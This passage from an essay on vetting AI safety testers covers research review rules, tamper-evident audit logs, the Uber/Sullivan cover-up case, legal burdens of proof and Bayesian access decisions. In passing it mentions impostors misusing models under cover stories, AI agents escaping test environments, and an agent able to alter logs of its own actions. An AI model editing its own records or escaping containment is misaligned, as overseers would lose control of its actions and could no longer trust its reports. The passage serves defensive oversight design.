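A scientist who fails to recognize and report such a result, or who deliberately denies the risk at the start, can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Funding agencies review the written statements for proposals they are considering. The federal body may also randomly audit up to 25% of the denials each year, so a false denial that gets past the agency has at most a one-in-four chance of a random audit that year.

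This arrangement is much closer to what dangerous AI tests need than a public registry of unread plans. Reviewers read the plan first, someone has to check the work against it, and the scientist knows when to stop. But the policy does not cover most AI evaluations. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. It applies once a scientist proposes to make the agent.

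The system is not yet working either. The review body was due by mid-October and guidance for institutions by mid-November, but no guidance appears to have come out by early December. Projects the government has already paused will stay paused until both exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main American funder of medical research.

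In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules worry about the vague wording. That wording also makes impostors harder to catch. Scientists must judge whether a dangerous result has a "non-trivial likelihood," and two honest experts could disagree about that, so it would be difficult to prove that a wrong answer was a lie.

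### Plausible plans, open-ended tests and sensitive files

The most serious objection is that impostors can file plausible plans. A plan still limits what they can do without breaking it. The GTG-1002 operators could hardly have filed one that named their targets, because a reviewer would have asked for the owners' consent. But a plan offers no protection if the approved output is what the impostor wants. Someone with permission to obtain one set of instructions for a dangerous virus can follow the plan exactly and still get the instructions. For tests like that, the reviewer should let the tester have only the scores.

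Testers may also object that they cannot plan for discoveries. A red-teamer often begins with a hunch and chooses what to try next based on how the model responds. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* adds that researchers who stick to a faulty plan can reach wrong conclusions, and that departing from it may improve the statistics.

An exploratory tester can file limits on the work without specifying each step. Dana could ask for 40 hours with one model on her own disconnected computers, rule out certain kinds of output, and promise to stop if she finds a flaw in current software. She could then file an amendment before continuing. Reviewers should be stricter with amendments that give the tester more dangerous material. When Hong and colleagues eased their requirements, participants did not get anything more harmful.

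A collection of plans is worth stealing because it could show a thief which models seem weak, which flaws testers are studying, and who will have working exploits next month. A public registry should therefore hold only a hash of each plan, a date and perhaps a general title. The reviewer can keep the full plan offline, with the most sensitive details in a separate file that only one or two people may open. The reviewer should not work for the AI developer, because a developer that saw the plan might change the model before the test or close the tester's account.

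Review also takes time. Goldacre and colleagues spent one to seven hours checking each trial, and AI testers run far more experiments than drug companies. Dana could file the original test on a standard form and start at once, and reviewers could check a random sample of such tests afterwards. An expert should read any plan to attack current software before the test starts, and a committee should examine tests involving dangerous pathogens.

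Even the federal target of 90 days would be slow for AI, since the six models in the p-hacking study all came out within about three months. Testers could avoid some of the delay by registering a protocol for models that do not exist yet. A committee could approve the questions, the limits and how the output would be handled in advance, so that testers could begin on the day a new model came out.

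## Whether logs and other records show what a tester intended

A reviewer can compare Dana's plan with her test only if someone kept an honest record of the test. An audit trail is a record, made at the time, of who did what with a model and what the model produced. Its value depends on when it was written and who could change it afterwards. The prosecution of Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, depended largely on both honest and dishonest records.

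### United States v. Sullivan

In 2014 a hacker took data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers, using an access key that someone had left in public code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began investigating Uber's security. Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked in a computer hacking unit, joined Uber in 2015 and helped the company respond to the investigation. On November 4, 2016, he testified to the FTC about how Uber protected its data.

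Ten days later, a stranger emailed Sullivan. Hackers had broken into Uber's private code, found more access keys there, and downloaded about 600,000 drivers' names and license numbers, among other data. Sullivan's team kept a running log of its response. Sullivan commented in the log that the breach might "play very badly based on previous assertions." The log also included a comment that he had just testified on the same subject.

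Craig Clark, a lawyer who reported to Sullivan, later told the jury that Sullivan had asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Uber's bug bounty program, which rewarded friendly hackers, normally paid at most $10,000, but Uber paid these hackers $100,000. They signed a nondisclosure agreement that described the theft as research, first under pseudonyms and then, once Uber had identified them, under their real names. In it they promised that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark testified that he told Sullivan this statement was wrong and Sullivan said it would stay.

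Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the hackers had found some of it unencrypted. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive learned this was false, fired him and made the breach public.

A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony (knowing about a felony and concealing it). The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. According to *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026), the judge warned that the next defendant in a similar case "would be going to prison," even one with the character of Pope Francis.

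Sullivan's misprision conviction depended on the hackers having committed a felony, so he had a reason to argue that they had permission. His lawyers argued in *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) that the federal hacking law lets a computer's owner decide when and on what terms to authorize access. On that theory, Uber could approve the break-in after it happened. Courthouse News reported that one of the lawyers told the appeals court there was "no bug bounty purity test." Judge Ana de Alba replied that changing the terms afterwards "does smell like a cover up."

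The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld both convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. Judge McKeown (2025), in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, pointed out that the law uses the present tense, applying to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization. A court must therefore ask whether the person had permission at the moment of access.

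The Ninth Circuit also worried that, under Sullivan's rule, hackers could steal data and then demand both a ransom and a retroactive change to the bounty program. Similarly, a company could withdraw permission retroactively, which would make an honest tester a criminal. The ruling therefore protects genuine testers as well as exposing impostors. However, the court left open whether a bounty program can authorize access in advance.

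Sullivan's best evidence was Clark's advice to the team that it could treat the hackers as authorized if it secured the data and obtained the agreement. Sullivan said he had reasonably believed this. McKeown answered that an agreement really meant to make the access lawful would have described that access accurately. And a year later, Sullivan was still calling the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to the new chief executive.

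On June 29, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026). Sullivan had asked it to review only the jury instructions on obstruction, so the justices did not consider retroactive permission.

### Records made at the time and records made later

Uber's response team wrote its log to work out what had happened. Some of the comments in it embarrassed the people who made them, which is a good reason to believe those comments. Sullivan and Clark, however, decided what they wanted the nondisclosure agreement to prove before they drafted it.

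Signing an agreement does not make its contents more truthful. A reviewer should ask whether the writer already needed an excuse when they made the record. Someone who logs a test as it happens doesn't yet know which details will matter, so it is harder for them to tailor those details.

Honest testers sometimes have to add log entries late. If Dana realizes on Friday that she forgot to log a deletion on Tuesday, she should write an entry dated Friday that explains the omission. The late entry is weaker evidence than one written on Tuesday, but backdating it would be much worse, because a reviewer who noticed would have reason to doubt the rest of the log.

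An impostor who plans ahead can also keep a false log from the first day. He then has to make it agree with records that other people keep, such as the AI developer's list of his requests.

### What the audit trail should contain

Dana's log needs enough detail for a stranger to reconstruct the test. Her 37th task, in which the model warned that a flaw might still exist in current software, could leave this trail:

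| Record | Dana's entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Verified user | Dana's account and security key | Which account and key made the request |
| Authorization | The university expert's dated approval of her plan | Whether the approval came first and covered the task |
| Prompts | Her full instructions to the model | Whether she asked for more than the plan allowed |
| Outputs | The model's warning, the score, and a hash of the exploit | How much dangerous material she received |
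| Tool actions | Every command the model ran, with the result | Whether the model touched any other computer |
| Exports | One encrypted copy, sent to the software's maker | Who else has the exploit |
| What happened to the results | Her report to the maker and the expert, and the later deletion | Whether she disclosed the flaw and kept her promises |

The last two rows matter most for catching someone who runs a good experiment and then sells an exploit, but they are the hardest to verify because copying and deletion usually happen on the tester's own equipment.

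Tool actions matter more as models work for longer without supervision. In one joint exercise, government institutes from several countries recorded each agent's prompt, its reasoning, the input and output of every tool, and its final answer. They counted partial completion of a malicious task as a failure, in a separate category from full completion. AISI concluded that assessing all the steps an agent takes is as important as assessing the outcome. A log of final answers alone might not show an attack that the agent began and then abandoned.

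In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, also recommended continuous monitoring of agents' behavior, decisions and tool use, with comprehensive logging. In November, after AI agents had escaped from several test environments, it published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for people who test models' hacking abilities. The guidance covers tests in which a model can run code or use a network, or in which the tester has weakened its safeguards. It treats monitoring as part of the test equipment and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards for control.

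The November guidance is meant to contain agents, but some of its advice would also help expose dishonest testers. For example, it recommends short-lived credentials that an operator can quickly revoke. A password that works only for one afternoon and one approved test would tie each log entry to a particular permission, and would be less useful to a thief.

Someone who sends queries to a public product needs a less extensive record than someone who borrows a model without safeguards. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, is a starting point for drawing such distinctions. It matches types of outside access with their risks, based on work with 39 experts.

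### How linked hashes reveal changes

Dana could hash her plan to prove that she had not changed it, and she can protect a log in a similar way by including in each entry the hash of the one before:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(text of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

Suppose an impostor runs Dana's experiment and his software records three events. The four-character codes below are invented, and stand in for real hashes of 64 characters:

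| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, model writes exploit for flaw 37 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:09, user copies exploit to a USB drive | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 10:15, user starts task 38 | b940 | 2fd8 |

That evening he changes entry 2 to "user deletes exploit," which changes its hash, say to e3a5. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b940, so a reviewer who recalculates the hashes will see that someone altered entry 2 after the software wrote entry 3.

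He can get around this by recalculating entry 3 as well. Its hash becomes 91c7, and the three entries agree again. A computer could rebuild a log of thousands of entries in about a second. The link is therefore useful only if somebody else holds a recent hash. If the software sent 2fd8 to the university at 10:15, the university will notice that the log now ends in 91c7. The hash it holds would also reveal the change if he deleted the last entry.

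*Can You Prove Your Log Wasn't Edited?*, by the newsletter writer arksher, describes two further protections: signing each entry cryptographically as the software creates it, and keeping the log in storage that nobody can overwrite. Neither helps much if the tester controls the signing key or the storage. An AI agent under test should not have access to either, or it could alter the record of its own actions.

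Hashes cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written. If the impostor types "deleted exploit" at 10:09 while copying it, the chain will preserve the false entry. They also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as photographing the screen with a phone. He could also do the incriminating work on an open-weight model at home and keep a flawless log of everything else.

A second record can expose some of these omissions. If Dana's log contains 100 requests and the AI developer's contains 140, she has to explain the other 40. But the developer has no record of what she did with the phone or the model at home.

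### Who should keep the log

Dana knows more than anyone else about what happened to her results, and she can record work on her own computers. But if she has done something wrong, she also has the most to gain from altering the log. A log that only the tester holds is therefore useful mainly for catching honest mistakes, unless someone else receives the hashes.

The AI developer handles every prompt and answer that passes through its service, and customers cannot edit its copy of them. Anthropic could describe the GTG-1002 operators' cover story because it ran the model they were using. But a developer does not normally see what a customer does with an answer after downloading it. The developer may also be the subject of the test, so if Dana and the company disagree about whether she broke the rules, the company should not be the only one with the evidence.

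A third party, such as a university or an auditor, has less reason to favor either side. But it sees only what the two sides send, needs money and security staff, and becomes another target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues propose arrangements for auditing AI companies that could also work for testers' logs. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and an AI system could summarize what is too sensitive to share. The auditors could then publish a redacted report and give the full version to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

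Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and acknowledge that auditors cannot yet achieve the highest two. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the audited company. Auditors should be at least as cautious about what a tester's logs prove.

Dividing the work is probably best for most tests. The developer would log prompts and answers, the tester would log what happened afterwards, and a third party would hold hashes of both logs. The third party would ask for the full records only in a dispute or for a random check. For tests involving dangerous viruses, the third party should run the computers itself, so that the tester has no separate copy to account for.

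### How far records reveal purpose

A good audit trail records most of what a judge would want to know about a tester's conduct, including which systems the tester touched, how many exploits the model wrote, where the work departed from the plan, and whether the tester told anyone about a new flaw. It is less helpful against an impostor who does everything Dana does and then sells an exploit, because his log would match hers until the sale.

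A suspicious log is therefore stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose that 2% of genuine testers and 30% of impostors leave a record of an unexplained copy. These figures are invented, since nobody appears to have measured the real ones. The likelihood ratios would be:

Unexplained copy: LR = 0.02 / 0.30 ≈ 0.07

No unexplained copy: LR = 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4

An unexplained copy would be 15 times as common among impostors as among genuine testers, and should prompt an investigation. A clean log would be only 1.4 times as common among genuine testers, because most impostors would also have one.

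The best written evidence of purpose in Sullivan's case was what people wrote to one another. Technical records could show that hackers had used stolen keys, but not why Uber paid them. Sullivan's comments in the response log and his later email showed much more about what he believed. A court can demand such messages when it has grounds to suspect a crime. An AI company should not routinely collect a researcher's private messages, so its reviewers will usually know less about purpose than a jury would.

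An impostor can also split the work among several accounts. One account might ask how a program stores passwords, another for a script to copy files, and a third how to avoid a security alarm. Each log could belong to an ordinary programmer. DNA suppliers had the same problem with the 1918 influenza orders.

Verified identities would help a company connect one person's accounts, but not accounts that belong to accomplices or that use a rival's model. Companies could compare suspicious patterns with one another, though this would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy. They would need to be careful not to treat similarity as guilt, since 50 students with the same homework might ask for much the same things.

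### Privacy and the danger of keeping everything

A complete log of security work can include a client's passwords, the layout of its network and flaws it has not yet repaired. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which an AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after the model has replied. A hospital may need such a contract to protect its patients. But if the company keeps no record of these exchanges, it cannot later check what a tester did.

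The customer could keep the full log and send hashes of it to a third party as the work proceeds. In a dispute, an honest customer could then produce the log and prove that nobody had changed it. An impostor could still claim to have lost the log, but the hashes would show that it had existed, and he would have to explain the loss. For the most dangerous model abilities, a company could reasonably refuse to offer zero retention.

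Independent testers have a different reason to worry, because a developer can use their records to anticipate criticism before they publish it. If Dana tests the public product, its developer might block her exact prompts and then announce that her results were out of date. The developer could reduce this risk by letting only its abuse investigators read testers' records and by logging each access. If a third party held the access log, Dana could find out whether the public relations department had read her records.

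The log can also be dangerous. Dana promised to delete her exploits within 30 days, but she won't have kept that promise if copies remain in the developer's records or her own backups. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* advises organizations to map how prompts and outputs are stored, retained and deleted. Dana should do this before her first task, because afterwards she may not be able to find or remove every copy.

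A tester's own log can hold a hash of each exploit instead of the exploit itself. If an identical file later turned up for sale, an investigator could match it to her test. A seller could defeat this check by changing a single character, so a failure to match would not clear her. The hash would still let her delete the dangerous file and keep some evidence that it had existed.

The rest of the log should last much longer. Uber kept its breach secret for about a year, and prosecutors did not obtain an indictment against Sullivan until September 2020, almost four years after the hackers got in. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so Dana might need the log to defend herself years after she deleted the exploits.

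## Who has to prove that the research was real, and how strongly

Suppose part of Dana's log has disappeared, and the jurors think her research story is about as likely to be true as false. Whether they should convict her depends on which side has to prove what her purpose was. A legislature can require the accused to prove that the purpose was research. It can instead let the accused raise the claim and require the prosecution to disprove it, or it can make a bad purpose part of the offense, so that the prosecution has to prove that purpose from the start.

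The result also depends on how much proof the law demands. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, a standard that Americans call a preponderance of the evidence and the British call the balance of probabilities. A speech published by the UK Supreme Court quotes a judge who restated this standard in 1974 as odds of at least 51 to 49. Criminal courts require prosecutors to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much stricter standard with no official number.

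### When the accused must prove the defense

In January 2003, Keshia Dixon bought several guns at two gun shows while under indictment for a felony. She admitted knowing this was a crime but said her boyfriend wanted the guns and had threatened to kill her and hurt her daughters. The trial judge told the jury that Dixon had to prove this claim by a preponderance of the evidence. The US Supreme Court upheld that instruction 7–2 in *Dixon v. United States* (2006).

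The prosecution still had to prove that Dixon knew she was lying on the forms and breaking the law, and her own testimony proved both. The threats might have excused her, but they did not change what she knew, so every element of the offense was present even if her story was true. Likewise, when the offense is simply knowing possession, every element can be present even if the defendant's claim to be doing research is true.

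The court also relied on an old rule that when the facts "lie peculiarly in the knowledge of a party," that party should prove them. Justice Kennedy added that the person who made the threats is often unwilling to testify, so prosecutors may have no practical way to disprove the defendant's story. A tester also knows her own purpose best. But Kennedy's reason is weaker for most AI tests, because a test on a company's model leaves a record with the company, while a threat made in private may leave none. Kennedy also warned that the result might differ for other defenses.

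The two dissenting justices would have required Dixon only to produce some evidence of duress. The prosecution would then have had to disprove duress beyond a reasonable doubt. The Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code published in 1962, takes the same approach. Justice Alito, who was in the majority, called the choice "a debatable policy question with an important empirical component." Congress can make that choice itself and can require even more of a defendant. Since 1984 it has required defendants who plead insanity to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a standard higher than the usual civil one but lower than the criminal one.

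In *United States v. Doe* (2013), the federal appeals court for the western states applied Dixon's rule to the public-authority defense. An American tester who relies on an official's permission may therefore have to persuade the jury that she had it.

### When the prosecution must disprove the defense

*R v Lambert* (2001) shows what can go wrong when the accused has to prove innocence. A jury convicted Lambert of possessing cocaine with intent to supply, although he said he had not known what he was carrying. The law gave him a defense if he could "prove" his ignorance, which the judge told the jury meant showing that it was more likely than not. A juror who thought there was a 40% chance he was telling the truth would have had to convict him, despite having what most people would call a reasonable doubt.

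The House of Lords dismissed Lambert's appeal because the Human Rights Act did not apply to his trial, which took place before the Act came into force. But the Law Gazette reported that the judges also said courts could read the drug law as imposing only an evidential burden, the British name for the burden of production. Once the accused has met it, the prosecution has to disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt. These remarks did not decide Lambert's case, but later courts have followed them.

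Three years later, in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords decided two appeals together, with opposite results. Sheldrake had been in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. He had a defense if he could prove that he was unlikely to drive before he sobered up, and all five judges held that he did have to prove it. Lord Carswell thought this was fair because the driver is best placed to know.

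In the other appeal, prosecutors had charged a man known as A with belonging to a banned terrorist organization. He had a defense if he could prove that he had joined before the ban and had taken no part in the organization's activities since. Three of the five judges held that A needed only to raise the issue. *Evidential or legal burdens on the defence* (2004), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes Lord Bingham's reasons. One was that A could have gone to prison for up to ten years for conduct that was not blameworthy. Another was that he would have found it almost impossible to prove he had been inactive, since terrorist groups do not keep minutes and other members would hardly testify for him. A had arrived in Britain as a stowaway, and the trial judge thought he might be a fantasist, so his own testimony carried little weight.

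Lord Bingham's point about records could count against AI testers. A court might reason that a tester can file a plan and keep a log, so it is fair to make her prove her purpose. That would suit a company with a compliance department, but a sincere amateur who kept poor notes is more like A, because he may be telling the truth and have no evidence of it.

*Sheldrake, Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* (Glover, 2006) offers a broader argument for making defendants like Sheldrake prove their defenses. Someone who chooses to take part in a lawful but dangerous activity, such as driving, can be taken to accept the burden in return for being allowed to do it. British courts have reasoned similarly about employers who create risks at work. The argument would fit a company that applied for authority to test image models, because the company chose the work and got legal protection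 in return. It fits an independent tester badly, because nobody has offered her a license. It also depends on the activity being lawful, which her trial may have to decide.

### When a bad purpose is part of the offense

A legislature can also define an offense so that an honest tester has not committed it. Under the American biological weapons law, prosecutors must prove that no peaceful purpose reasonably justified what the defendant had. The UK Parliament went further in section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which punishes people who run or moderate an internet service "with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse." A moderator does not have to prove that she lacked that intention, although she would be wise to offer any evidence she has.

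A law could ban possessing an exploit except for research, or ban possessing one for any purpose other than research. Both versions describe the same guilty people. Glover repeats a similar example from the legal scholar Julius Stone: "all animals have four legs except gorillas" means the same as "all animals which are not gorillas have four legs." The choice between a defense and an element matters when the jury cannot decide whether the research was real. The defendant is then convicted if research is a defense they have to prove, but acquitted if a bad purpose is an element of the crime.

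Glover agrees with another scholar, Campbell, that making something a defense is more than a matter of wording. By doing so, legislators express the judgment that the conduct is wrong enough to need an excuse. That judgment is reasonable for a tool built to produce images of child abuse, but much less so for exploits for old software flaws, which security workers handle every day.

### Britain's 2026 Act uses different burdens for similar tools

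Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act* creates the offense of making, possessing or supplying an image generator built to produce child sexual abuse images. It adds the main defenses to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46B. There is no general defense for research. People who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defense, but they have "to prove" that this was their purpose. The same wording applies to members of the intelligence services and to people working for Ofcom, the internet regulator.

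The UK Parliament chose a lighter burden in the same Act for devices used to steal cars. A person charged with having one has a defence if they did not intend or suspect that anyone would use it for theft. Under section 150, the defence succeeds if they bring "sufficient evidence" to raise the issue and the prosecution fails to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum sentence is five years, the same as for an image generator.

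In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate*, the policing minister, Diana Johnson, gave the example of a defendant who runs a company supplying legitimate electronic devices. She said that once he had shown this, the burden would return to the prosecution. She also said that a defendant would have to "establish" the facts, which sounds stricter than the wording of section 150. The opposition spokesman, Matt Vickers, more accurately said that the defendant would have to provide enough evidence to raise the issue.

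A trader found with a signal booster therefore gets the benefit of a reasonable doubt, while a charity worker found with an image generator may not, even if she was examining it to help the police. Johnson defended the burden on traders by saying that the car devices have few legitimate uses. Image generators built to make child abuse images have even fewer, which is a good reason to ban them, but convicting an investigator by mistake is still just as serious.

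A court might read "to prove" in section 46B as requiring only enough evidence to raise the issue. The Act uses lighter wording elsewhere, which suggests that Parliament meant "to prove" literally. However, the House of Lords gave A the lighter burden even though the Terrorism Act 2000 listed defenses that carried only an evidential burden and his was not among them. A court could distinguish his case, because a professional investigator usually has an employer and records to rely on. The courts are unlikely to settle this soon, because the offense is new.

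The list in the Terrorism Act includes section 58, the ban on possessing information useful to terrorists. A tester who saves a model's bomb-making instructions therefore has to raise her reasonable excuse but does not have to prove it. Ministers should take the same approach in the regulations for authorized testers of image models. The tester could produce her authorization, which is easy to check, and the prosecution would then have to prove that she was doing something other than authorized testing.

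### Exposing a pretext in three steps

American discrimination law has a procedure for testing whether somebody's stated reason is the real one. Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in 1964 when it cut its workforce. He then joined a protest in which people stopped their cars on the roads to the company's plant. The next year the company advertised for mechanics, and Green applied. It turned him down and gave his part in the protests as the reason. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases:

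1. The worker shows facts that make discrimination plausible. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for an open job, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for its decision.
3. The worker gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext, for example because the company rehired white workers who had done something equally serious.

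At the second step, the employer only has to produce a reason. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1981 that the worker must still persuade the court that the employer discriminated. Green was given the chance to do this and lost.

An AI company could borrow these steps before closing a tester's account. Suppose Dana's plan covers only old flaws, but the company finds that she has asked 60 times for an exploit against a router now on sale. The company would first show her those requests and the limit in her plan. Dana might then explain that one success surprised her and she wanted to know how reliable it was. The company could then check whether she recorded her failures, whether she told the router's manufacturer, and whether other researchers who measure reliability use products that people still depend on. The second step is useful because it commits Dana to one explanation, which the company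 can compare with the evidence.

Critics disagree about what should happen when the explanation turns out to be false. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge did not believe the employer's reasons for firing Melvin Hicks, a halfway house worker, but thought the real motive might have been a personal grudge. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Hicks did not automatically win. The dissenters objected that this would help employers who lied. For testers, the majority's rule is better. Dana might lie about the router to protect a client or hide a mistake, and neither would make her an impostor. A false explanation is strong evidence of a bad purpose, but the company should still ask what else could explain the lie.

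Other critics object to the steps themselves. In 2012 Judge Diane Wood, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, proposed replacing them with the single question of whether a reasonable jury could conclude from all the evidence that the employer had discriminated. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that judges had invented the steps without a basis in the text of the law and that courts had struggled to apply them. Their criticism is persuasive about the final decision, because evidence that looks weak at each step may be strong as a whole. A company should use the steps to get an explanation and then weigh everything it knows.

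### What each piece of evidence adds

One way to weigh evidence together is to start with the odds that a person is genuine and multiply them by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. Suppose that 10,000 people ask for access to a model with fewer safeguards, and that 9,900 are genuine testers and 100 are impostors. The odds that any one of them is genuine are 99 to 1. Suppose also that 80% of the genuine testers can show an affiliation with a known organization, but only 20% of the impostors can. All these figures are invented. For a person who has an affiliation:

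LR = 0.80 / 0.20 = 4

99 × 4 = 396

The odds rise to 396 to 1. If the person also files a plan and follows it, and this is three times as common among genuine testers, the odds become 396 × 3, or 1,188 to 1. For a person without an affiliation, the calculation is:

LR = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

99 × 0.25 = 24.75

Counting people gives the same odds. The row for followed plans assumes that 90% of affiliated genuine testers and 30% of affiliated impostors follow their plans.

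| Group | Genuine testers | Impostors | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 9,900 | 100 | 99 to 1 |
| With an affiliation | 7,920 | 20 | 396 to 1 |
| With an affiliation and a followed plan | 7,128 | 6 | 1,188 to 1 |
| Without an affiliation | 1,980 | 80 | 24.75 to 1 |

Someone without an affiliation is still 96% likely to be genuine, because 24.75 / 25.75 ≈ 0.96. A company that refused everyone in this group would keep out 80 of the 100 impostors, but it would also turn away 1,980 honest people. It could ask them for other evidence instead. If an unaffiliated tester followed a plan, the odds that she is genuine would rise to about 74 to 1. But the company can't know whether she will follow a plan until she has started work, so it would have to give her something less dangerous first.

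### How sure a company needs to be

Whether 96% is good enough depends on what the person wants. Let p be the probability that she is genuine, B the benefit of helping a genuine tester, and H the harm of helping an impostor. Helping her does more good than harm on average if:

pB > (1 − p)H

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)B gives:

p / (1 − p) > H / B

The left side is the odds that she is genuine. The expected harm and benefit of helping her are equal when the ratio of an impostor's harm to a genuine tester's benefit equals those odds. At 24.75 to 1, the company should help an unaffiliated tester if the harm from one impostor would be less than 24.75 times the benefit from one genuine tester. At 1,188 to 1, the harm can be up to 1,188 times the benefit.

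The required proof therefore rises with the harm. If the harm equals the benefit, the company needs to be just over 50% sure. It needs to be about 99% sure if the harm is 100 times the benefit, and 99.9999% sure if the harm is a million times the benefit. Even the affiliated tester who followed her plan would fall short of that last figure by a factor of about 840. No ordinary credential is strong evidence on that scale, and passing the DNA suppliers' checks provided almost no evidence.

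For the most dangerous tests, reducing the harm an impostor could do is usually easier than finding more proof. Cutting that harm to a tenth has the same effect on the decision as finding evidence ten times as strong. If a sponsor runs the test and gives the tester only the scores, an impostor gains much less, so the company does not need to be as sure who the tester is.

The company should count only the extra harm its help would cause. If the impostor could get the same answer from an open-weight model, a refusal prevents very little. The company should also count benefits to the public, because it may see no value to itself in a test that embarrasses it, and would then demand far too much proof from the tester.

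The same reasoning explains why courts use different standards. The civil standard of just over 50% makes sense if mistakes in favor of either side are equally bad. For criminal cases, the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio means a jury should convict only if it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure of guilt.

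Helping an impostor make a virus is a worse mistake than refusing a genuine tester, but in a criminal trial, punishing a genuine tester is worse than acquitting an impostor. A company can therefore be right to refuse someone whom a jury would be right to acquit. For example, a 4% chance that the person is an impostor is far too high for the company to help with the virus, but far too low for a jury to convict.

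### Where the calculation is weak

Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which here means that impostors with an affiliation are no more likely to follow a plan than impostors without one. But the 20 impostors with an affiliation are probably the best organized, and some may have a government behind them. If they follow their plans as often as genuine testers do, following a plan is no evidence that a tester is genuine, and the odds stay at 396 to 1.

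The calculation also needs a base rate, the share of impostors among the people who ask. Nobody knows this rate, because a company's records include only the impostors it caught. If one person in ten were an impostor, the odds that someone is genuine would start at 9 to 1. They would rise to 36 to 1 for a person with an affiliation and fall to 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance, for a person without one. The share of impostors probably differs between people who want help checking their own code and people who want help with a pathogen.

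Once impostors learn that an affiliation helps, more of them will get one, as GAO's investigators did with their invented companies. If 60% of impostors had an affiliation instead of 20%, the likelihood ratio would drop from 4 to about 1.3, and the odds that an affiliated applicant is genuine would be 132 to 1. A company that kept using the old figure would overestimate those odds by a factor of three for the applicants it trusts most.

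A company can deal with some of this uncertainty by trying several sets of numbers. If an impostor would do only twice as much harm as a genuine tester would do good, odds of just 2.25 to 1 that the tester is genuine are enough, so the company should help. If the harm is a million times the benefit, it should refuse under every set of numbers used here. Between these extremes, a small change in a guess may change the answer, so the company should not treat the result as settled.

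### Who should prove what at each stage

The burden should depend partly on who can get the evidence, and this changes as a case moves from a request to a trial.

| Decision | Who should have to prove what | How strongly | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing access | The applicant shows who she is and what she plans to test | More as the possible harm rises | Mostly the applicant |
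| Suspending an account | The company shows a breach and, if the tester explains it, shows that the explanation is false | More likely than not | The company has the requests and answers; the tester has her plan and knows what happened afterwards |
| Civil suit | The company proves its claim; the tester shows that she met the conditions of any safe harbor | More likely than not | Both, because each can demand the other's documents |
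| Prosecution | The tester raises the research claim; the prosecution disproves it | Beyond reasonable doubt | The police, who can search her devices and get the company's logs; the tester knows her purpose |

It is fair to make a person who asks for access prove that her research is real, because the company knows almost nothing about her and a refusal does not punish her. But the company should accept evidence that an independent tester could provide. If it accepts only an employer's letter, a tester without an employer cannot qualify, whatever her plan or past work.

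Suspension is more serious, since it can destroy work in progress, and by then the company has evidence of its own. The company should be able to block a dangerous account at once on reasonable suspicion. To keep the account closed, it should have to tell the tester what it believes she did wrong and show that her explanation is probably false. An independent reviewer could examine any evidence too sensitive to show her.

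In a civil suit, a company that claims a tester broke its terms normally has to prove it. A tester who relies on a safe harbor can reasonably be required to show that she reported the flaw on time and stayed within the rules, since she should have the records. The company should have to prove any charge of bad faith. HackerOne's guide calls for clear evidence of bad faith, which is sensible because the charge could end a researcher's career.

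The dissenters in *Dixon* had the better rule for research claims in prosecutions. A defendant could easily raise the claim, because her own testimony may be enough, so prosecutors would have to prepare to disprove it in many cases. That is real extra work, but they have better tools for it than any AI company. They can search a suspect's computer, question the people she worked with, and look for a buyer. Their task is hardest when she ran an open-weight model at home, where no company kept a log. Even then, a jury can count missing records against her without the law requiring her to prove her innocence.

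## When an AI developer or a government is the one claiming research

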